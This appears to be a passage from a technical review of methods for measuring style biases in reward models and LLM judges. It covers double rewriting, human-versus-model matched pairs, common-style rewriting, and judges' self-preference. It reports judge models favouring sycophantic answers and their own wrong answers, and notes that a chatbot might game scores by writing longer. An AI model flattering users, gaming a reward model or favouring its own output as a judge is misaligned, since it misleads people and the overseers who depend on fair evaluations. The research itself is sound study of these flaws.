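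The proof is then short. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the scores an answer would earn with and without the attribute, apart from anything the rewriter may alter by accident, and let $r$ be the average contribution of the rewriter's habits. The comparison becomes

$$(q_1 + r) - (q_0 + r) = q_1 - q_0$$

If the habits contribute $r_1$ when the model adds the attribute and $r_0$ when it removes it, the estimate is off by $r_1 - r_0$. The error is the same for answers that began long and answers that began short, so averaging over both doesn't remove it.

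A single rewrite can even be more accurate in that case. Suppose half the originals are long, half are short, and their grammar and layout contribute $o$ to the score in both groups. The single-rewrite error is then $r_1 - o$ for the short originals and $o - r_0$ for the long ones, and the average of the two is half of $r_1 - r_0$. The second rewrite is most useful when the long and short originals differ in grammar and layout, or when one group is much larger than the other.

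The second assumption can fail too. Suppose the language model adds headings to everything it rewrites, and the reward model gives higher scores for headings in long answers but not in short ones. The long version gains more from its headings, and the procedure counts the difference as an effect of length.

### Lengthening and shortening

The direction of a rewrite is especially likely to matter for length, because the model has to add something to lengthen an answer, such as reasons, examples or filler, and has to leave something out to shorten one.

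Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples from ELI5, a collection of answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Four of the originals are long and four are short. The scores come from ArmoRM, an open reward model, and average as follows:

| Original answers | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.109 | 0.138 (long) | 0.134 (short) |
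| Long | 0.123 | 0.114 (short) | 0.114 (long) |

The naive estimate for these eight answers is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how the estimates can differ. In both groups, the first rewrite changed the average score and the second hardly changed it. Lengthening the short answers raised their average score by 0.029, and shortening them again lowered it by only 0.004. Shortening the long answers lowered their average score by 0.009, and lengthening them again did not change it.

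Tidying could explain the results for the short answers, since they would stay tidy when the model shortened them again. It explains the results for the long answers less well, because the model presumably tidied those too, yet their scores fell.

Another possible explanation is that content carries over from one rewrite to the next. The original answer about SSDs (solid-state drives) says only that smaller form factors are available. The re-shortened version still explains that SSDs are smaller than hard drives and suit compact devices, which the original didn't. When a long answer is shortened and then lengthened again, the model can't restore a point it dropped, because it sees only the shortened text. This breaks the assumption that each rewrite's errors are drawn independently from the same distribution.

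If that explanation is right, double rewriting compares long and short versions with similar content, and the small estimate is close to the effect of length alone, which would suit a study of presentation. But a chatbot might still be able to raise its scores by writing more, because the short answers gained 0.029 from lengthening that also added material.

For some answers, the two methods give effects in opposite directions. In one of the paper's full examples, a 71-word answer explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, but garbles a phrase about how muscles contract. The model lengthened the answer to 117 words and repaired the phrase, and the score rose from 0.113 to 0.127. It then shortened the answer to 56 words, and the score rose again, to 0.138. The estimated effect of length is therefore +0.013 with a single rewrite and -0.011 with a double rewrite. All three versions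 make much the same points, so the double-rewrite estimate is more believable here. However, the final version is shorter than the original, so the second rewrite didn't exactly undo the first.

Double rewriting can fail badly when the attribute is part of the substance. In a test of helpfulness, the original text described treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164. The less helpful rewrite, "There are pills and talking", lost the information in the original and scored 0.047. When asked to make this more helpful, the model replied as if to a customer and asked for more details. That reply scored 0.040. The double-rewrite calculation therefore implies that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, although the original was clearly better than both rewrites. Reber and colleagues didn't show the model the original prompt during rewriting, and they acknowledge that this could be a problem for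 attributes such as helpfulness.

### Tests with planted correlations

To check the method, Reber and colleagues built datasets in which the attribute under study went along with something else.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The reviews that began with a vowel tended to contain typos. One started "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064. The rewriting model changed this to "Picture being asked by your date", which scored 0.096, and then to "Imagine being asked by your date", which scored 0.095. For the three printed examples of this kind, the single-rewrite estimate averages −0.021 and the double-rewrite estimate is practically zero. In two of them, the first rewrite still began with a vowel, but the score rose because the rewriting model had corrected the typos.

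Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is. Length alone doesn't make a review more positive, so its effect should be close to zero. Reber and colleagues drew several samples of about 9,000 film reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, while in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate became large as length and sentiment grew more closely linked, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

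Another test used samples in which helpful answers were increasingly likely to be complex as well. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but it shouldn't change with the mix of answers in the sample. The naive estimate rose steadily, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double rewrite varying less.

These results are good evidence that the method resists misleading correlations in a dataset, but weaker evidence that lengthening and shortening produce equal errors. An error of the same size in every sample would leave the estimate steady but wrong, and a sentiment classifier does not score an answer higher for the extra facts that lengthening can add.

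### Length effects in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several open reward models that ranked highly at the time. For one of them, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the naive estimate, so much of the model's apparent preference for long answers seems to come from other qualities that long answers tend to have.

A second model, OffsetBias, was designed to remove several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it had little length bias, but it penalized complex writing. ArmoRM also had little length bias, and it didn't penalize complexity.

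The difference between naive and causal estimates matters when correcting a reward model. The correction by Huang and colleagues, for example, relies on average scores at each length, which have the same weakness as the naive estimate.

Reward models can also err in the other direction, by penalising verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, using both the ordinary and verbose versions. An older model did no better than chance with the ordinary version, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse with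 the verbose version, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for long answers.

The verbose answers came from a single rewrite, so other changes the rewriter made could account for part of the effect. Rewriting them again to make them concise and comparing the two rewrites would help separate the effect of length from the effect of those changes.

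### Later uses and criticisms

Several later studies also try to keep a rewriter's habits out of their results. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that they also showed to people. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests for length bias by comparing two rewrites with each other. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit a reward model to be less sensitive to attributes such as length. They use rewrites that lengthen or shorten answers to learn how the model represents length. A separate term accounts for changes that all the rewrites share, so that general polish is not mistaken for length.

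In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) criticize the idea of changing just one attribute of a text. Every edit also changes the wording, and there are many ways to make the same change. An answer can become longer through examples, warnings or repetition, and each may affect the score differently. Double rewriting can cancel the effect of the general polish that rewriting adds, but it can't settle which kind of "longer" the researcher meant. Reber and colleagues accept that a different rewrite instruction can change the attribute being tested, and they recommend reading sample rewrites and adjusting the instruction.

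Yang and colleagues suggest comparing each edit with a kind of placebo, a paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the meaning. When they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is little evidence of sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affected medical advice from language models, and the effect was larger than the placebo's in only 5 of 120 tests. However, the comparison still revealed a clear gender bias in a separate task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

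This criticism applies less to double rewriting, which averages increases and decreases in score. If paraphrasing moves scores up and down at random, the average stays correct and only its margin of error grows. The 14.9% figure, however, counts every change of answer in any direction, so random changes make it larger.

The method also can't discover a preference that nobody thought to test, because the researcher has to choose the attributes in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest why one answer scored higher than another. To test each suggestion, it added that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether the scores moved as predicted. In the best results for FsfairX, additions worked 65% of the time, removals 59%, and both together 48%.

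Each of these tests uses only one rewrite, but requiring a behaviour to pass both gives some protection against polish. If rewriting raises scores in general, an irrelevant behaviour can pass the addition test, but it should fail the removal test because the score will rise there too.

Whether unintended polish matters also depends on the purpose. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) combines the verdicts of several judge models. It compares each judge's scores for original texts and single rewrites, then reduces the influence of score patterns that shift with presentation. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with the human choice 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method tested. A rewrite that changes tone as well as length does little harm here, because both are presentation, but one that drops an important fact may lead the method to ignore a real loss of quality.

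Shin and Sala use automatic checks to discard rewrites that change what the judges are supposed to assess. Judge models aren't always reliable for such checks. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) found that they missed a changed qualifier more often when it was part of a broader rewrite.

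## Matched pairs shown to people and to models

Double rewriting can show that a reward model scores an answer higher when the answer contains a list, but not whether that is a mistake, because readers may like the list too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the same matched pairs to people, reward models and judge models, and compared their choices.

### Five features, 100 pairs each

The researchers studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad statements in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote each answer twice, once with more of the feature and once with less.

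To test the effects of length, structure and jargon, the researchers used single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language technology research because these call for specific answers.

Three people judged each pair. Each chose a version or declared a tie and gave a short reason, and the majority decided the result. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain, and nobody judged more than three pairs per feature. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew what the study was about and could probably tell which version was meant to be vague, so the human result for vagueness is weaker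 evidence than the others.

The researchers ran the same pairs through four reward models and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). All four reward models were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, so their agreement with one another means little. The judge models are now well over a year old.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two numbers. Skew is how often an evaluator chooses the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often a model's choice differs from the human majority's choice on the same pair. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model chooses the version with more of the feature in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $N$ pairs,

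$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Suppose there are ten pairs, each with a longer and a shorter version.

| Evaluator | Chose the longer version in | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pairs 1–4 | 40% | – |
| Model X | Pairs 1–6 | 60% | 20% |
| Model Y | Pairs 5–10 | 60% | 100% |

Models X and Y have the same skew, but X disagrees with people on two pairs and Y on all ten. A model can also have the same skew as people and still choose differently from them on many pairs.

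Miscalibration needs a baseline, because two evaluators who strongly prefer the same feature will often agree even if they ignore everything else. If a model's choices are unrelated to people's, and the model's skew is $m$ and people's is $h$, the expected miscalibration is $m(1-h) + h(1-m)$. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

### Where people and models differed

The table gives the averages for the four reward models. The human figure for vagueness and the range for length are estimated from the study's published averages.

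| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 26–44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly lower | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Roughly 10–20% | About 61% | Over 50% |

People shared the clearest apparent bias in the study, an 89.5% preference for structured answers. On this evidence, a reward model that favours lists correctly predicts what its readers prefer. However, the low miscalibration doesn't show that the models can predict when people want a list. Two evaluators that independently chose the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on about 19% of pairs, not far above the 12.6% observed.

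When the two versions differed in length, people chose the longer one in about a third of pairs, while reward models chose it in three fifths. When they differed in jargon, people mostly preferred plain language, and the reward models were split almost evenly. On the jargon pairs, the models' choices matched people's no more often than unrelated choices would have.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. If the models' and people's choices had kept the same skews but been unrelated, they would have disagreed in about 46% of cases, so the models' choices on these pairs were only weakly related to people's.

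The judge models chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The judge models also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. A developer who replaced a reward model with a judge model to avoid one of these preferences could therefore introduce another.

### How reliable the human votes are

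Each human figure comes from fewer than 100 pairs, because some pairs had no clear majority. The 33.7% for length matches 30 pairs out of 89, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. People therefore leaned towards the shorter versions, but the sample is too small to measure precisely how strongly.

The votes on individual pairs are less dependable than the averages. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by giving a pair 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. This score can't fall below 66.7%, and three people flipping coins would average 75%. The results were 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon, 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. The length score means that only about 16% of the length pairs had a unanimous vote.

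A different three people would often have produced a different majority on the same pair. Even a model that always chose the answer the average reader prefers would disagree with many of these majorities, so part of the 39.4% is noise in the human votes. The problem is worst for sycophancy, where people split evenly and agreed with each other about as often as they would have by flipping coins. If the human votes were effectively random, any model would have a miscalibration of about 50%, whichever answers it chose.

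An even split can also mean that readers have opposite tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how users' preferences vary among answers judged equally accurate. The users differed most over links, emoji and tables, followed by hedging, length and bold type. When users differ like this, a majority vote among three strangers produces a single verdict that may suit only some readers.

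### Did only the presentation change?

In the study's example of a lengthened answer, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. These are new facts, so a reader may prefer the long version for its substance. It also contains many phrases such as "muscular fortification", so a reader may reject it for its jargon. If other pairs were similar, the length result reflects at least the combined effects of length, added facts and jargon.

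The vagueness pairs differ in substance by design, because GPT-4o was instructed to write the specific version by picking the most relevant aspect and explaining it in more depth. In the printed example, the two versions also differ in format, with the vague one in a bulleted list and the specific one in paragraphs. Some of the models' apparent preference for vague answers could therefore be a preference for lists.

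The appendix gives the same instruction, word for word, for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, which is probably a copying mistake. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the versions meant to be unstructured may have kept their lists, and the 89.5% figure would not measure a preference for lists.

The result on jargon depends on who the readers are. GPT-4o wrote the technical versions for "a technically proficient audience" and the plain versions for non-experts, but the people judging them were members of the general public, and specialists might have chosen differently.

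### Length: lawyers judge longer and shorter work

A larger experiment on length, with expert readers, found nearly the opposite. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers usually preferred the document written to the higher standard, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

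To separate the two, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewrite had about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, then judged 300 of the new pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

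Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$, by assuming that the reversal changed only the sign of $L$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. At equal length, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time, and about two thirds of its original advantage over an even split was associated with length. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for $Q$ of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

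The assumption behind the split is doubtful, because a model given twice as many words will probably add analysis as well as padding. The researchers say that $L$ may include real quality. In the original comparisons, a larger gap in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer document, so they may have reacted to which document was longer but little to the size of the gap.

The lawyers' preference for length and the general public's preference for brevity are compatible. A one-sentence question about exercise needs only a short answer, and GPT-4o was told to lengthen it and change nothing else. Legal documents benefit from covering difficult cases, and the model wrote the longer ones from scratch. The two experiments suggest that readers like extra length when it adds useful content, but neither measured content separately.

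### Formatting: a small test with less agreement

The strong human preference for lists has less support elsewhere. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers in markdown with the same content in plain prose. Two readers, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five judge models chose it much more often on the same 30 pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

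Two readers can't represent readers in general, and these two agreed on only 53% of pairs. Still, the gap between 57% and 89.5% is large. The two experiments used different rewrites. Soumik's pairs put the same content into two formats. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make an answer "more structured", which could also mean putting its points in a better order, and readers may value that organization more than the bullets.

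The judge models' preference for markdown also varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for maths and factual questions, but had no overall preference in creative writing. A sensible reader might choose in roughly the same way, so some of the preference may reflect markdown's usefulness.

### Tone: changing the manner and keeping the verdict

Sycophancy is especially hard to test as presentation because making an answer more agreeable can also change its substance. If a user suggests that modern art is lazy, an answer can acknowledge the user's frustration and keep the same substance, or it can concede the point.

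In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separated presentation from substance. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with replies telling the poster they were. Language models rewrote the replies to be more receptive, for instance by acknowledging the poster's view, while keeping the verdict. The rewrites were almost exactly as long as the originals. In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared originals and rewrites side by side and rated each on a seven-point scale.

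Receptive rewrites scored 1.50 points higher than the originals for human comments, but only 0.13 points higher for AI answers. Isley and colleagues found that the AI answers were already much more receptive than the human comments, which left less to improve. Each text was also rewritten only once, so general polish may account for part of the gain, especially when a language model reworked a blunt forum comment. The 0.13-point gain is the relevant figure for comparisons between AI answers, and it suggests that a warmer tone alone has little effect on people's ratings.

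The experiment also showed that people prefer a receptive tone whether or not they want the poster excused. Participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions of the human comments just as clearly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of ordinary human comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena, and found that the preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than the rejected ones. This fits the even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

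People may respond differently over a whole conversation. In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the three AIs also differed in what they said, but the result is a reason not to assume that the even split on single answers applies to longer use.

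### How little data it takes to create a preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models could have learned to reward both features from these imbalances, but the correlation doesn't prove that they did.

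In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024, *From Lists to Emojis*) directly tested whether training pairs that favor lists cause a reward model to prefer them. They removed every pair containing lists from a training set, then added a few pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list.

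| Added list pairs, as a share of the data | List version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs, and it produced most of the effect. Bold type needed more pairs. The preference for it rose from 57.5% to 61.0% with the smallest addition and to 88.0% with an addition of 0.70%. The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from, because the formatted version always won and nothing else differed. In ordinary data, lists sometimes lose and the content varies, so the same number of examples would probably have less influence. But the experiment shows that a strong preference in a reward model needn't reflect a strong preference in the people who supplied the data.

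### Retraining on matched pairs

A few pairs might be able to remove a preference as well as create one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, with the altered answer still marked as rejected. This took between 500 and 1,000 examples per feature.

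Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench test hardly changed. The change in miscalibration varied widely between features, as shown below in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
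| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would produce. For length, the models chose the longer version much less often after retraining, but agreed with people hardly any more than before. They had not learned to recognize which long answers people disliked.

The estimates for list structure and sycophancy got worse, though both intervals include zero. This is expected, because the method trains a model to prefer answers without the feature. People preferred lists as much as the models did, so there was no excess preference to remove, and retraining left the models with a weaker preference for lists than people had.

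The result for vagueness also needs caution. The human votes it uses are the researchers' own, and GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing from the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style of vagueness, which would help less with other vague answers.

Correcting one preference can strengthen another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX chose the version with a list 68.5% of the time, while OffsetBias, a successor meant to be less biased, chose it 84% of the time.

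## Rewriting both answers into one style

Retraining a judge on matched pairs corrects only the preferences that developers already know about. Common-style rewriting, also known as paraphrase normalization, leaves the judge unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite both answers into one style before the judge compares them. If the rewriting works, it evens out length, layout, tone and favourite words together, along with differences that no one thought to measure. But it may also change what the answers claim.

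### Ways to equalize style

In the most direct version, a model that wrote neither answer rewrites each one separately. It gets the same instruction both times, for instance to use plain, neutral prose and keep every claim. The judge then compares the two rewrites, which differ in content but have the same writer.

When the judge model wrote one of the two answers, it can rewrite only the other one. Both answers are then in the judge's own wording, so it can't pick out its own answer by style. But the judge's answer stays intact, while the other answer can lose content in the rewrite.

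A researcher can also write each of two answers in two styles. Suppose a correct answer and a wrong answer each have a formal and a casual version. The judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it is the formal one and 70% when it is the casual one. The 20-point gap measures the judge's preference for formal writing, and the 80% average measures how well the judge recognizes correct content.

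Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, crossed correctness with language in this way. They used multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, and defined a judge's preference for English as

$$\text{accuracy when the correct answer is in English} - \text{accuracy when the wrong answer is in English}$$

When the question was in English, the judges favoured English answers in most cases. This design requires faithful versions of each answer, though style differences can remain. Human translators produced the versions here, while most studies of style use a language model.

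### What a 12-point drop could mean

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 500 prompts and chooses A's answer on 300 of them, or 60%. A third model then rewrites all 1,000 answers into one style, and the judge chooses A's answer on 240 prompts, or 48%. The drop of 12 percentage points can be attributed to A's presentation only if several conditions hold.

The rewriting has to preserve the content of the answers, or at least damage both models' answers equally. Let $s$ be the points A owed to its presentation, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the points each model loses because the rewriting damages its content. Then

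$$\text{drop} = s + d_A - d_B$$

Damage from rewriting cancels out only if it affects both answers equally. Otherwise, it becomes part of the estimated effect of presentation. Suppose that after rewriting, 90 verdicts switch from A to B and 30 switch from B to A, for a net loss of 60 wins for A. If 20 of those 90 switched because the rewriter dropped a useful point from A's answer, a third of that loss comes from lost content. Reading the pairs whose verdicts switched is an easy way to find such cases.

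The rewritten answers also have to match in style. If A's are still warmer or better organized than B's, the 48% includes some of A's advantage in presentation, and the full advantage was worth more than 12 points.

The judge must also be as good at recognizing better content after the rewrite as before. If the rewrites are so bland that the judge starts to guess, win rates move towards 50%. Guessing alone could lower A's win rate from 60% to 50%, which would explain up to 10 of the 12 points. Pairs with a known right answer would reveal this, because the judge's accuracy on them would fall.

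The common style has to suit both answers. Plain prose works for advice about a difficult letter, but train times are harder to look up in prose than in a table. Chance also affects the size of the drop, which with 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points if the two rounds are treated as separate samples.

Both answers in the second round are rewrites, so the rewriter's general polish should cancel out, as in double rewriting. But A's and B's answers differ in content, so the rewriter may damage one more than the other.

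### When a judge recognizes its own answer

Researchers have studied these methods mainly as a remedy for self-preference, a judge model's tendency to choose its own answer, which is harmful when the other answer is better. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether disguising who wrote each answer reduces self-preference.

Mahbub and Feng used multiple-choice questions about passages averaging around 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a short reason. Five of the models then acted as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge saw the passage and the question, then picked the better of two answers, its own and a competitor's. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and discarded verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

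The three larger models overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a 73% win rate against the others, although its answer was the right one in only 66% of the pairs. The two smaller models underrated themselves.

Mahbub and Feng suspected that judges favoured answers they recognized as their own. In a separate test, they asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. On pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming that answer correlated with choosing it (0.63). This doesn't show which causes which, since agreeing with an answer may also lead a judge to claim it.

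They then had another model replace just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to recognize their answers, and less likely to choose them when they were wrong. The same thing happened with four additional judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong | After synonyms | Recognizes its own answer | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
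| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement is real but small, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The figures only partly support the explanation based on recognition, because Mistral Small's accuracy rose the most even though its recognition rate hardly changed.

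Disguising an answer can also make a judge reject it when it is correct. With those cases included, replacing words with synonyms raised overall accuracy for six of the nine judges but lowered it by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the clearest harmful self-preference.

### Why paraphrasing had the opposite effect

To see whether removing every difference in wording would help more than changing two words had, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Harmful self-preference increased, and the judges became better at telling which answer was originally theirs.

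Mahbub and Feng conclude that when both answers have the same style, the judge picks the one whose content it agrees with. A judge that chose option C after reading the passage probably still rates C as correct, so it favors the answer that gives C and can also identify that answer as its own.

This probably explains how the judges could still recognize their own answers. It doesn't fully explain why self-preference rose, because the judges also agreed with their own answers before the paraphrasing. Removing one reason to choose an answer should make the choice less likely, unless the judge then gives more weight to the remaining reasons. That may have happened, but the paraphrases could also have been worse than the originals, since each judge was restating an argument for an option it had rejected and may have weakened it. Human raters checked the quality of the synonym replacements but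 not of the paraphrases.

Mahbub and Feng compared the influence of style and agreement by making them favor different answers. The judge wrote a new argument for the competitor's correct option, and the competitor wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then had to choose between the option it had rejected, now supported by its own argument, and the option it had originally chosen, now supported by the competitor's.

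The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that strong models favour their own writing even over their original choice. The two smaller judges became less accurate, apparently because the competitor's argument strengthened their belief in the wrong option.

The larger judges' results are puzzling given the paraphrasing result. In both experiments, the judge wrote the text for the correct option, yet accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. One difference is whose argument supported the correct option. After paraphrasing, it was the competitor's argument in the judge's words, and the judge's own argument still supported the wrong option. In the crossed test, the judge's own argument supported the correct option. The larger judges may therefore have been responding to the argument more than the wording.

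That could still be a bias towards their own reasoning, or their arguments could have been better. Showing the crossed pairs to a judge that wrote neither argument would help to tell which.

### Conflicting evidence on self-preference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found that equalizing style reduced self-preference. They used open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, which have no answer key, so a panel of other models decided which answer was better. On 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The researchers measured self-preference as

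$$\text{judge's win rate for its own answers} - \text{panel's win rate for the same answers}$$

DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. With the attractive style, the score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5 72B. Chen and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may account for the rest.

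The two studies used different tasks and different rewriters. In one, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers, so either could have lost content, whereas in Mahbub and Feng's experiment only the competitor's answer could have.

The score used by Chen and colleagues can also show self-preference where there is none. Suppose a weak model wins 30% of comparisons according to the panel. If that model guesses at random as a judge, it picks its own answer 50% of the time, which gives it a self-preference score of 20 points.

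Rewriting could also lower that score without affecting any bias. If DeepSeek-V3 repaired the weak model's clumsy answers, a panel might give the repaired versions 42% of the wins. The guessing judge would still give them 50%, so its score would fall from 20 points to 8.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this kind of error. They take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than the competitor's, and replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the competitor. Self-preference is then

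$$P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

If a judge picks both equally often, it is bad at judging that question but isn't favouring itself. The researchers applied this control to the set-ups of both earlier studies, among others. The results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, all competing with Llama 3.1 70B, show how much it matters:

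| Judge size (billions of parameters) | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was choosing almost at random. Chen and colleagues had given it a self-preference score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model a score of 2.1, and concluded that larger models are less biased. With the control, the larger models show more self-preference, which agrees with Mahbub and Feng.

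Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On the reading questions used by Mahbub and Feng, the excess was 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout and negative for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The reanalysis of these questions didn't use DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as judges, so it doesn't show how much of their preference was genuine.

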